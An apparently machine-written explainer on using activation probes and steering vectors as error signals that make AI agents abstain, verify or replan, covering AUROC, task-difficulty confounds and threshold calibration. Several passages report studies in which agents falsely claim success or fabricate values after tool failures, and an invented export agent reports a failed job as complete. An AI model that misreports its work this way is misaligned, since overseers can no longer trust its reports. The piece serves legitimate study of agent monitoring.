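# Using activation-level error signals to make AI agents abstain, verify or replan

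## How a reading of a model's activations can change what an agent does

An activation-level error signal is a score, computed from the numbers inside a language model, that predicts whether the model's current answer, action or run is wrong. Developers want such scores mainly for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task over many steps and call tools such as a search engine or a command line. An agent can delete records or move money before anyone has read its output, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody relies on it. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, therefore recommends automated monitors that follow an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and then halt the run or pass it to a person. Such a monitor can examine the agent's text and actions, and also the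 model's internal numbers, which often contain information about a coming failure that the text does not show. The practical question is whether acting on that information helps agents cope with changed conditions, and what drawbacks it has.

In an invented example, an agent exports a company's files every night with a command named export_files. Since the last run, an engineer has renamed the command to export_archive. The old name still runs without an error, but it exports nothing and returns an empty list. The agent calls it, gets the empty list, tries twice more, and then reports that the export is complete. Its final message is the same as the night before, when the export worked.

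Agents do make the export agent's mistakes, though some are more common than others. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks and injected a single fault into most of the runs: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a plausible but wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. After a fault, some agents called the same tool at least three times in a row, in as many as 22.2% of trials, but they rarely repeated a call with exactly the same arguments, as the export agent does.

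False reports of success are common enough to matter. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6–26% of faulted runs end in confident fabrication. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value their tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response showed that it had failed. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut this dishonesty by an order of magnitude. Any method that reads activations therefore has to compete with simple prompt changes, although in Kraishan's trials a line asking agents to check each result made no difference to detection.

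### Activations, probes and steering vectors

An agent runs in a loop. The model receives an observation, such as a tool's output, and decides what to do next by writing text that specifies an action. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model processes on the next pass. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls each pass a round, and a run is a series of rounds that ends in success or failure. In the export case, the observation is the empty list, the decision is the model's choice to try again, and the action is another call to export_files.

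During the "decide" step, the model processes its context as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The model represents the token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back in. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or hidden state. It depends on everything earlier in the context, so the activation at the end of the third call to export_files can reflect the two empty lists before it.

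A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts something about the run. Most are linear, and a linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), then squeezes that sum into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted probability of failure. With only three numbers, let h = (1.2, −0.4, 2.0), w = (0.5, 1.0, 0.9) and b = −0.8. The sum is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.2 is about 0.77. Developers obtain w and b by fitting them to activations from past cases whose outcomes they know.

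Developers use a steering vector to change an activation rather than read it. While the model generates text, a program replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector, a direction that developers associate with some behaviour, and α sets the strength of the change. The later layers then compute from the altered activation, so the model may write something different.

If we steer the activation in a direction that lowers the probe's score, the lower score is not evidence of a better run. In the example, taking v = −w and α = 1 moves h to (0.7, −1.4, 1.1) and p falls from 0.77 to 0.30. This drop follows from the arithmetic alone, and it would be just as large if the agent kept calling export_files.

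### How well a score separates failures from successes

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Suppose the export agent has run on five nights. Two runs failed, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three succeeded, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each failure with each success gives six pairs, and the failure has the higher score in all of them except the pair of 0.4 and 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

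AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an agent also needs a rule that turns a score into a response. This rule is the trigger, and it is usually a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag the runs at 0.9 and 0.6, catching one failure, missing the other and interrupting one good run. At 0.35 it would catch both failures and still interrupt the good run. At 0.7 it would catch one failure and interrupt no good runs. The AUROC is 0.83 at every threshold, and the choice among them depends on how bad a missed export is compared with a needless interruption.

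AUROC also depends on which runs are included. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of two bug-fixing tasks from the Django web framework, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solves one task nine times and the other only once. A predictor that scores every attempt at the easy task 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9 reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, without using any information from the runs themselves. Within either task, all ten attempts have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The pooled AUROC is calculated over all the runs together, and the within-task AUROC over runs of one task by one model. A high pooled AUROC could mean only that exports fail more often than other jobs, so the operator needs the within-task AUROC to decide whether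 to interrupt tonight's export.

A model's activations can reveal errors more reliably than its text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compared the two on maths problems. On average, models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the solution separated wrong solutions from correct ones with an AUROC of about 0.95 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but only 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter version. At the smaller model's first reasoning step, the probe reached 0.79, while a classifier that used only the words reached 0.59.

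That gap is large, but the comparison classifier was a simple word-frequency model. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a stronger baseline that combined several output-side signals. Adding hidden states to it raised AUROC by between 0.0016 and 0.0596, depending on the model and task. Activations seem to help, but how much depends heavily on how good the alternative is, and neither comparison involved an agent with tools.

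### From a score to a response

On each pass of the loop, the system reads a score from the activation at a chosen layer and token, compares it with a threshold, and responds if the score is too high. The token position determines what the response can still change. A score read just before the model starts its reply can influence the whole reply. A score read at the end of a written tool call comes in time to block that call, provided the program has not yet executed it. A score available only after the export has run comes too late to affect that attempt, although it may prevent the next two.

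A program outside the model can respond to the reading without changing the model's computation. Ruan and colleagues use a probe at each of the first six rounds of a run. The probe reads the hidden state at the final token of the action the agent has just written, and a separate program aborts the run if the probe's score exceeds that round's threshold. For the export agent, such a program could stop the run after the first empty list and alert an engineer.

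A program can also put a sentence into the model's context and let the model continue from there. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to predict whether a question needs a tool. Depending on the probe's score, a program starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", a technique known as prefill. This cut tool calls by 38%, with a 1.7% loss of accuracy. The export agent's reply might begin by saying that the last result was empty and that the command may have changed. The method relies on the model to continue sensibly, which it may not do.

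The remaining option is to change the activations. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged reasoning models' activations over passages where the model abandons one approach for another, which they call backtracking. They subtracted the average over all their data and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding it made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The experiment did not use an error score to decide when to apply the vector. A system that did would add the vector only when the score passed a threshold, to make the export agent more likely to drop export_files after a suspicious result. However, Yuan and colleagues and *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) both found that errors a probe detects well can still be hard to correct.

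All of this requires access to the model's hidden states. An operator can use serving software that exposes them while the model runs, or recover them afterwards by passing the logged runs through the model again, as Ruan and colleagues did in their experiments. The second method is good enough for research, but it recovers the states too late to stop a live export.

### What abstaining, verifying and replanning each require

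Whichever route the response takes, the system also needs enough information to make the response useful. Abstention, which means withholding an answer or ending a run, requires the least, because the system only has to detect that the run is probably going wrong. A single number can indicate this, so the export agent can stop and report that it did not finish, even if nobody has worked out why.

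Verification is an extra check before the system relies on an answer, a belief or a proposed action, and it needs a specific target. The system cannot tell from a score of 0.77 whether the fault is in the command name, the file path or the destination folder. Somebody has to choose a check in advance, such as listing the destination folder and counting the files, or leave the choice to the model. *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) describes a controller that works from text alone, and its verifier has to return more than a probability: whether the current goal still fits the task, whether the next step is ready or blocked, any missing prerequisite, and the supporting evidence. A probe might supply some of this information. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports classifiers on internal representations that predict the type of error as well as its presence, but an error type is less specific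 than a diagnosis such as "the command has a new name".

Replanning means revising the remaining steps in the middle of a run, which requires an alternative. The controller in *Verify–Backtrack Loop* inserts a missing prerequisite before a blocked step when the verifier proposes a usable one. If the verifier proposes none, the controller continues with the current goal and leaves diagnosis until after a failure. The export agent could find an alternative, export_archive, by listing the available commands. Without that list, it would have to guess at a new plan. Kraishan's results are consistent with this. Reasoning models changed course after a fault 10.4 percentage points more often than their standard counterparts, but they noticed the fault 9.3 points less often and recovered no more often.

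### Early history

The work began with single answers rather than agents. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic asked models for the probability that a proposed answer was true, P(True), and trained them to predict whether they could answer a question, P(IK), for "I know". The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there, meaning that the stated probabilities did not match how often the models were right. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on hidden-layer activations from true and false statements. On topics left out of training, it reached 71–83% accuracy, depending on the model. They also proposed that a system should mark a flagged statement as false, or delete it and generate another, an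 early outline of the loop of score, threshold and response. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to find the parts of a model most closely tied to truthful answers and shifted the activations there during generation. Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA model, went from 32.5% to 65.1% truthful answers on a benchmark of common misconceptions but became somewhat less helpful. It was less clear what these classifiers had learned to detect. Kadavath and colleagues warned in a footnote that a model trained to predict its own knowledge could be learning how hard a question is for anyone, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) later argued that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness.

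## Training a probe and checking what it detects

Kadavath and colleagues' worry about difficulty applies to agents too. A probe picks up whatever separates failures from successes in its training data, which may be only how hard the task is. The labels developers choose, the activations they read and the way they split their data all affect how likely this is. To check whether a probe detects only difficulty, they have to compare failed and successful runs of the same task.

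### Choosing the label

The easiest label to collect is the final outcome. Developers run the agent many times, record which runs succeed, and attach that result to every activation in the run. Ruan and colleagues trained the probes in their abort cascade this way. But if the export agent correctly reads its settings, correctly finds the destination folder, and then calls the old command, all three steps get the label "failure", although only the last was a mistake. A probe trained on such labels estimates how often similar runs fail. That could be enough for deciding to stop, but it does not locate the mistake.

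Answer correctness is a more direct label when the right answer is known, as with the maths problems that Yuan and colleagues used. An agent's intermediate claims, such as "the folder is empty", rarely come with known answers, so developers have to write a check for each kind of claim or label the claims by hand.

They can also label each step by what tends to happen after it. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Actions to Understanding* for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 agent in two text-based simulations. The agent carries out school-level science experiments in ScienceWorld and household chores in ALFWorld. The researchers let the agent continue from each step to the end several times and averaged the final rewards to get the step's reward, r. If the export agent has just called export_files and two of ten continuations end with a real export, then r = 0.2.

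A reward of 0.2 still needs a cut-off before it becomes a label. Kaur and colleagues set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with a calibration set of earlier ones. They calculate one p-value against successful steps and another against failing steps:

p_s = (successful calibration steps with reward ≤ r, plus 1) / (all successful calibration steps, plus 1)

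p_f = (failing calibration steps with reward ≥ r, plus 1) / (all failing calibration steps, plus 1)

A small p_s means that successful steps rarely have a reward this low. The step gets the label "failure" if p_s is below 0.1 and p_f is not, and "success" if p_f is below 0.1 and p_s is not. Otherwise it gets neither label.

Suppose the calibration data for the export agent contain 19 successful and 19 failing steps. None of the successful steps has a reward of 0.2 or less, so p_s = 1/20 = 0.05. Twelve of the failing steps have a reward of 0.2 or more, so p_f = 13/20 = 0.65. The call to export_files therefore gets the label "failure". For a step with r = 0.5, four successful steps have rewards at or below that value and three failing steps have rewards at or above it. This gives p_s = 5/20 = 0.25 and p_f = 4/20 = 0.20, so the step stays out of the training data.

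With a threshold of 0.1, at most 10% of truly successful steps get the label "failure", and at most 10% of truly failing steps get the label "success". This guarantee assumes that new steps resemble the calibration steps and that the calibration steps were correctly sorted into successes and failures. The method also needs an environment that developers can repeatedly reset to the same point, which is easy in a simulation but hard with a company's live files.

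Kaur and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer and timestep. On ScienceWorld, probes at the four reported layers were 83–100% accurate on familiar kinds of task and 50–100% accurate on unfamiliar ones. On ALFWorld, accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%. They suspect the ALFWorld labels were worse because that environment gives a reward only at the end, while ScienceWorld gives partial credit for sub-goals. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with measuring each one on about 20 labelled steps, so small differences between layers probably mean little.

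Step labels do not solve the difficulty problem either. On an easy task, most continuations succeed from the first step onwards, so nearly every step has a high reward. A probe could predict many of these labels by recognising the task.

### Choosing where and when to read

Most of these experiments read the activation at the last token of a step or action. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) describes this choice as a convention rather than a proven optimum. There is no standard layer. Before evaluating their stopping rule, Ruan and colleagues tried each layer and chose layer 14, 20 or 28, depending on the model.

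Fixing the layer in advance matters because testing many combinations of layer and step is likely to produce a significant result by chance. Mehta and Datta scanned 11 layers at five steps, which makes 55 combinations. If the tests were independent and none of the combinations contained a signal, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test would be 1 − 0.95^55, or about 94%. They corrected for the number of tests, called their original finding exploratory, and repeated the experiment on two other models. The association reappeared, but the strongest layer was different each time.

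Developers also have to choose a moment they can identify during a live run. They can use "after five turns" but not "a quarter of the way through", because nobody yet knows how long the run will be. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two kinds of moment using Automata, a published predictor that summarises the agent's activity. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the quarter-way point and 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered a similar amount of each run. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so most of the quarter-way point's apparent advantage probably came from information about how long the run would last.

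Runs that finish early also complicate later readings, because they drop out of the sample. In Ruan and colleagues' data, over a third of runs ended within the first two rounds. A probe at round 6 is therefore tested on a different mix of tasks from a probe at round 1, and that difference could explain a change in AUROC.

### Keeping each task on one side of the split

Developers train a probe on one part of their data and test it on another. If they assign each run to a part separately, attempts at the same task will usually end up in both. The probe can then learn to recognise the task and predict failure from how often attempts at it failed in the training data. Activations make the task easy to recognise. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used them to identify which code repository an agent was working on, with an AUROC of up to 1.00.

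The remedy is a grouped split, which puts all the runs of a task on the same side. Ruan and colleagues split their data this way, as did Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. A grouped split prevents the probe from memorising individual tasks, but the probe can still use features that hard tasks share. For example, a long problem description or an awkward repository may predict failure on tasks that the probe has never encountered.

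### One hundred pairs from two Django tasks

The two Django tasks, one solved nine times in ten and the other once, show how far the shortcut can go. With ten failures and ten successes in total, AUROC compares 100 pairs. Counting a point for each pair in the right order and half a point for each tie, the predictor that never looks at the run does as follows:

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Scores (failure, success) | Points |
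|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.9, 0.1 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 4.5 |

The total is 90 points out of 100, for a pooled AUROC of 0.90. The 18 pairs from within a task are all ties, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. In general,

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

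where w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and model. Here w is 0.18 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99.

The weight w shrinks rapidly as the number of tasks grows. It was at most 0.07% in the four main collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, and at most 0.16% in a further check on the tool-use benchmark tau2-bench. If w were 0.07% and the cross-task comparisons stayed the same, improving a monitor from chance to perfect at telling apart runs of the same task would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

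### How much early probes detect within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues needed repeated attempts by the same model at the same task to measure the within-task part. They studied observable behaviour in three public collections: 80,036 coding runs by three Llama-3 models on SWE-agent, 67,074 coding runs by a single Qwen model on SWE-rebench, and 6,834 runs by 17 models across the ten domains of LiveClawBench. They studied activations in a fourth collection, in which two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each attempted 500 software-repair tasks ten times. That collection stores the exact tokens each model processed, so they could replay the runs and recover the hidden states.

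Researchers cut each run after turn 1, 3, 5 or 10 and took the activation at the last token from layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. They trained linear probes on these activations, keeping all attempts at the same task in either the training set or the test set. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. Across all combinations of turn and layer for both models, only one probe remained significant after correction for multiple testing, a Qwen probe with an AUROC of 0.551.

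A broken pipeline could also produce results near 0.5, so they added a feature that encoded the outcome, and the probe detected it with an AUROC of 1.000. They also trained a baseline on three measures of the run's length so far, in tokens and turns. At each of the four cut-off points, this baseline beat the best Laguna probe, which used thousands of activation values, by between 0.029 and 0.093 on pooled AUROC. The baseline's within-task AUROC was 0.502–0.503, so it was almost no help in predicting which attempt at a task would fail.

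These results make a strong early signal unlikely, but a weak one could still exist. The Laguna data were precise enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53. They don't include runs longer than 16,000 tokens because of memory limits. Both models worked on code, so activations might be more informative in other kinds of tasks.

Predictors based on behaviour did little better early on, though some improved as the run went on. On SWE-agent, the comparison looked like this:

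| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task for that model, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the loss of short runs does not fully explain the increase. On SWE-rebench, however, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through turn 20.

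The difference may come from the agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, failures were harder to predict in stronger models. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This is a correlation, and it comes from behaviour rather than activations, but it suggests that results from small models may not carry over to the much stronger ones that companies deploy.

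### Why difficulty is enough for planning but not for interrupting

If a developer has both Django tasks to solve and a limited number of tokens, the scores of 0.1 and 0.9 are useful because they indicate that an attempt at the easy task is much more likely to succeed. The developer only has to compare the two tasks to choose between them.

A threshold of 0.5 would stop all ten attempts at the hard task, including the one that would have succeeded, but would not stop the one failed attempt at the easy task. Stopping the hard attempts partway might still save tokens, but the developer could save more by not starting them. The score can justify interrupting a run only if it changes with what happens during that run.

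Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets. With 2 million tokens, Qwen solved 53 tasks on average when it took them in turn, and about 167 when they were ranked by Laguna's success rate divided by Qwen's token use. They then tested early stopping on 250 Laguna tasks, using the Automata predictor after five turns. Early stopping alone solved 17–49 fewer tasks than allocating tokens by difficulty, and did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Combining the two solved 0.6–4.2 fewer tasks than allocation alone, though every confidence interval included zero.

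The researchers also simulated monitors of known quality to find out how good a monitor would have to be for early stopping to help. On the Laguna tasks, early stopping started to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

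The range of 0.84 to 0.93 comes from replays of coding tasks and is based only on how many tasks get solved for a given number of tokens, so it should not become a general pass mark. A weaker signal could be worth acting on if the response uses few resources, like listing the files in the export folder, or if a bad run could delete records. But 0.55 is a weak basis for any response that can spoil a good run.

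### Applying the test to high reported figures

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports one of the highest AUROCs for an agent. Linear probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted failure on ALFWorld three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989. They did far better than a behavioural baseline, random projections of the activations, and chance, as estimated by a permutation test. With step-number information removed from the activations, the AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer. It averaged 0.99 on held-out types of task, 0.88–0.91 on two new collections of runs, and 0.97–0.98 on a Llama model.

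These checks make it unlikely that the result is noise or a count of steps, but none of them compares failed and successful runs of the same task. The task could be identified from the same activations with 83.4% balanced accuracy, so the probe could have relied on how hard the task was. Holding out whole types of task does not rule this out, since a new type can also be recognisably hard. The probe may well detect something beyond difficulty, particularly because three steps before failure can be late in a run, when run-level signals tend to be stronger. An AUC of 0.989 cannot confirm this without a within-task figure.

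A probe can have a high pooled AUROC without being able to tell correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether the model will solve a maths problem. After four tokens, the rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, comparable to the published result, but among attempts at the same problem its AUROC was 0.496, about chance. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a difficulty estimate that ignored the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.873.

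The published experiment used one attempt per problem, so w is zero and the pooled AUROC, however high, contains no comparison between attempts at the same problem. Bulut recommends either a within-problem evaluation or a baseline that uses only the question. In his test of two small models, such a baseline had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding early signals from the run raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, which is too wide to exclude a moderate benefit. His later probe, aimed at within-problem differences, found a small average signal, mostly from three problems with few failures.

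Ruan and colleagues' early results need the same check. They used grouped splits and a behavioural baseline. They also ran each task four or eight times, so their data should allow a within-task comparison.

### Detecting a failure without identifying it

A probe that detects real failures may still not show how to respond to them. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, examined wrong solutions to hard maths problems by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cut each solution at many points and had the model continue from each one several times. This separated three kinds of failure. In a capability gap, almost no continuation succeeds, even from the start. In a near miss, some continuations succeed from every point tested, so another attempt could work. In the remaining cases, some continuations succeed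 until a particular step, such as one that introduces a sign error, but almost none succeed after it.

An agent should abstain when a problem is beyond its capability, try again after a near miss, and go back to before the fatal step when there is one. Subhnil and colleagues trained a standard probe on whether the final answer was correct, but it was little help in choosing among these responses. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe for the larger model missed 47% of near misses, compared with 80% of capability gaps and 81% of cases with a fatal step, which a simple continuation could not fix.

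How the probes ranked the two types of failure also depended on their design and training. For the larger model, the standard probe rated a solution with a fatal step as more likely to be correct than a near miss in 76% of comparisons. A differently designed probe, trained on how often continuations succeeded, did so in only 40%. The two probes differed in several ways, so the training labels may not be the only cause. A low score from one probe does not reliably indicate the type of failure.

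Finding the fatal step was harder still. These steps tend to come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that uses only the solution's length and always picks a point a fixed fraction of the way through. For the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the right place 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for this purpose did so 46.3% of the time and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings.

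The labels may be part of the problem, since each is based on only 4 to 16 continuations. Another possible cause is that, for about half of the solutions, the activation stored for the final step came from an earlier step. A probe trained without these problems might do better. For now, to undo a mistake, an agent would need to find the step containing it by another method, such as running continuations, which takes far more computation.

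The overall detection result was also modest. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, had 0.78 and 0.77. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe was using information in the hidden states, and both leads were smaller. The solutions they tested were all to maths problems and involved no tools.

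### Detecting that an agent has settled

A probe can also detect a real change in the run that has little to do with error. Mehta and Datta studied what they call representational commitment, the tendency of an agent to settle on one interpretation early and follow it to the end. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions that require searching for evidence, ten times each. At each step, they measured the cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point in the same direction) between the activations of different runs. If the ten runs have similar activations at step 4, the agent has presumably settled.

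Run lengths varied less for questions whose runs had more similar activations, with a correlation of −0.35. Much of this correlation arose because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar activations and behave alike. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted variability better, with a correlation of −0.63, and after the researchers controlled for it, activation similarity added no detectable predictive power.

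Settling did not indicate whether an answer was correct. The average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent nearly always got right and 0.932 for questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer. Linear probes on individual runs predicted correctness with an AUC between 0.34 and 0.56. Correctness varied little between runs of the same question, since the agent answered 64 questions correctly every time and 23 incorrectly every time. The outcome again depended mostly on the question.

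Two related experiments also found signals tied to a model's decisions. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) describes a signal that predicts the model's answer before the model states it, including when the answer is wrong. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) grouped the activations of reasoning sentences into clusters and found that some became more common near a decision. One cluster accounted for 14.0% of the sentences in which the agent committed to an action, compared with 5.9% of other sentences at similar positions. These clusters seemed to reflect changes of decision in general rather than the detection or correction of errors.

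A measure of settling could still help decide where to direct effort. Mehta and Datta used three partial runs of a question to predict whether its full runs would vary a lot, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Encouraging the agent to settle is riskier. A prompt telling it to commit to a strategy made its behaviour 28% less variable than a neutral prompt of the same length did, but accuracy was 90.8%, against 92.3% for the standard agent. They advise against using the prompt generally because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation. If ten runs of the export agent all accepted the empty list as a finished job, they would look settled, and only a separate check of the destination folder would show that nothing had arrived.

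## Withholding an answer or stopping a run early

A system that withholds doubtful answers makes fewer mistakes but also loses some correct answers. Researchers describe this trade-off using coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A probe scores every answer, and the system withholds the 30 with the highest error scores. This removes 20 wrong answers but also 10 right ones, so users receive 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Coverage is 70%, and selective risk falls from 30% to 10/70, or 14.3%. Withholding 30 answers at random would have removed about nine wrong ones and left the risk at about 30%.

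Comparing two systems on only one of these numbers can be misleading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of a cautious model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and a bolder one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The bolder model makes far more mistakes, but it might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They therefore compare systems at the same coverage. When the answers themselves stay the same, selective risk at coverage c is

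risk = (r₀ − (1 − c) × q) / c

where r₀ is the error rate before any withholding and q is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. In the example this gives (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.667) / 0.70 = 0.143. At a fixed coverage, a better error score lowers the risk by raising q. The only other way to lower it is for the model to answer more questions correctly in the first place.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

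Developers choose the threshold using labelled questions that they did not use to train the probe. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest rule, which is to take the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among the answers it lets through on these calibration questions within the target. A threshold that lets through 70 answers with 10 errors would meet a 15% target, because its error rate is about 14%.

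However, ten errors in 70 could be due to chance. Their experiments used 150 calibration questions per dataset and target error rates between 5% and 30%. A probe's actual error rate differed from the target by an average of 6 percentage points on general-knowledge questions and 22 points on biomedical ones. These averages include a penalty for thresholds that let no answers through.

A stricter rule uses a Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with the observed count. For 10 errors in 70 answers, the 95% upper bound is about 23%, so the data do not support a limit of 15%. Small samples cannot support strict limits, even when they contain no errors. Developers need at least 29 accepted answers, all correct, to support a limit of 10%, because a system with a true error rate of 10% would get 28 answers in a row right slightly more than 5% of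 the time.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to set thresholds for accepting answers to multiple-choice science questions. The thresholds are meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10% for at least 95% of possible calibration samples. This guarantee applies to the average over all accepted answers, so one group of questions can have a much higher error rate. It also assumes that the labels are right and that future questions resemble the calibration questions.

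The bound is exact only for a threshold that developers choose before seeing the calibration data. Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds on the same data and kept the most permissive one that passed. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the error rate on test questions exceeded the limit in 11% of trials instead of 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but the choice among 100 thresholds and chance variation in the test questions may also have contributed.

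Conformal risk control, a related method, limits the average loss over repeated use. Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that its standard guarantee does not cover selective risk, because the guarantee requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold gets stricter. In the example with 10 errors in 70 answers, withholding one more wrong answer lowers selective risk to 9/69, or 13.0%, but withholding a right one raises it to 10/69, or 14.5%. Their own method therefore guarantees control only in the limit of very large calibration sets.

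The assumption that future questions resemble past ones can easily fail. Salem and colleagues set a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. Defining "hard" with the same score they used for the threshold may explain part of this, but the figure was still 31% when they took difficulty from another model. Changing the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning raised the error rate to 20.3%. Resetting the threshold on examples with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% but reduced coverage from 67% to 36%. Their score was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, but a threshold on a probe's score depends on the same assumption.

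### How probes compare with entropy

The main alternative to a probe is semantic entropy. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. If all the samples mean the same thing, the entropy is zero and the system treats the answer as reliable. The method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

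To test whether a probe could catch these cases, Phillips and colleagues trained a linear one to predict whether the answer would be correct from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. For the Qwen model, many right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions had an entropy of zero, and the probe's scores helped separate the right answers from the wrong ones. On this dataset, the probe had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy and 0.910 for the two combined.

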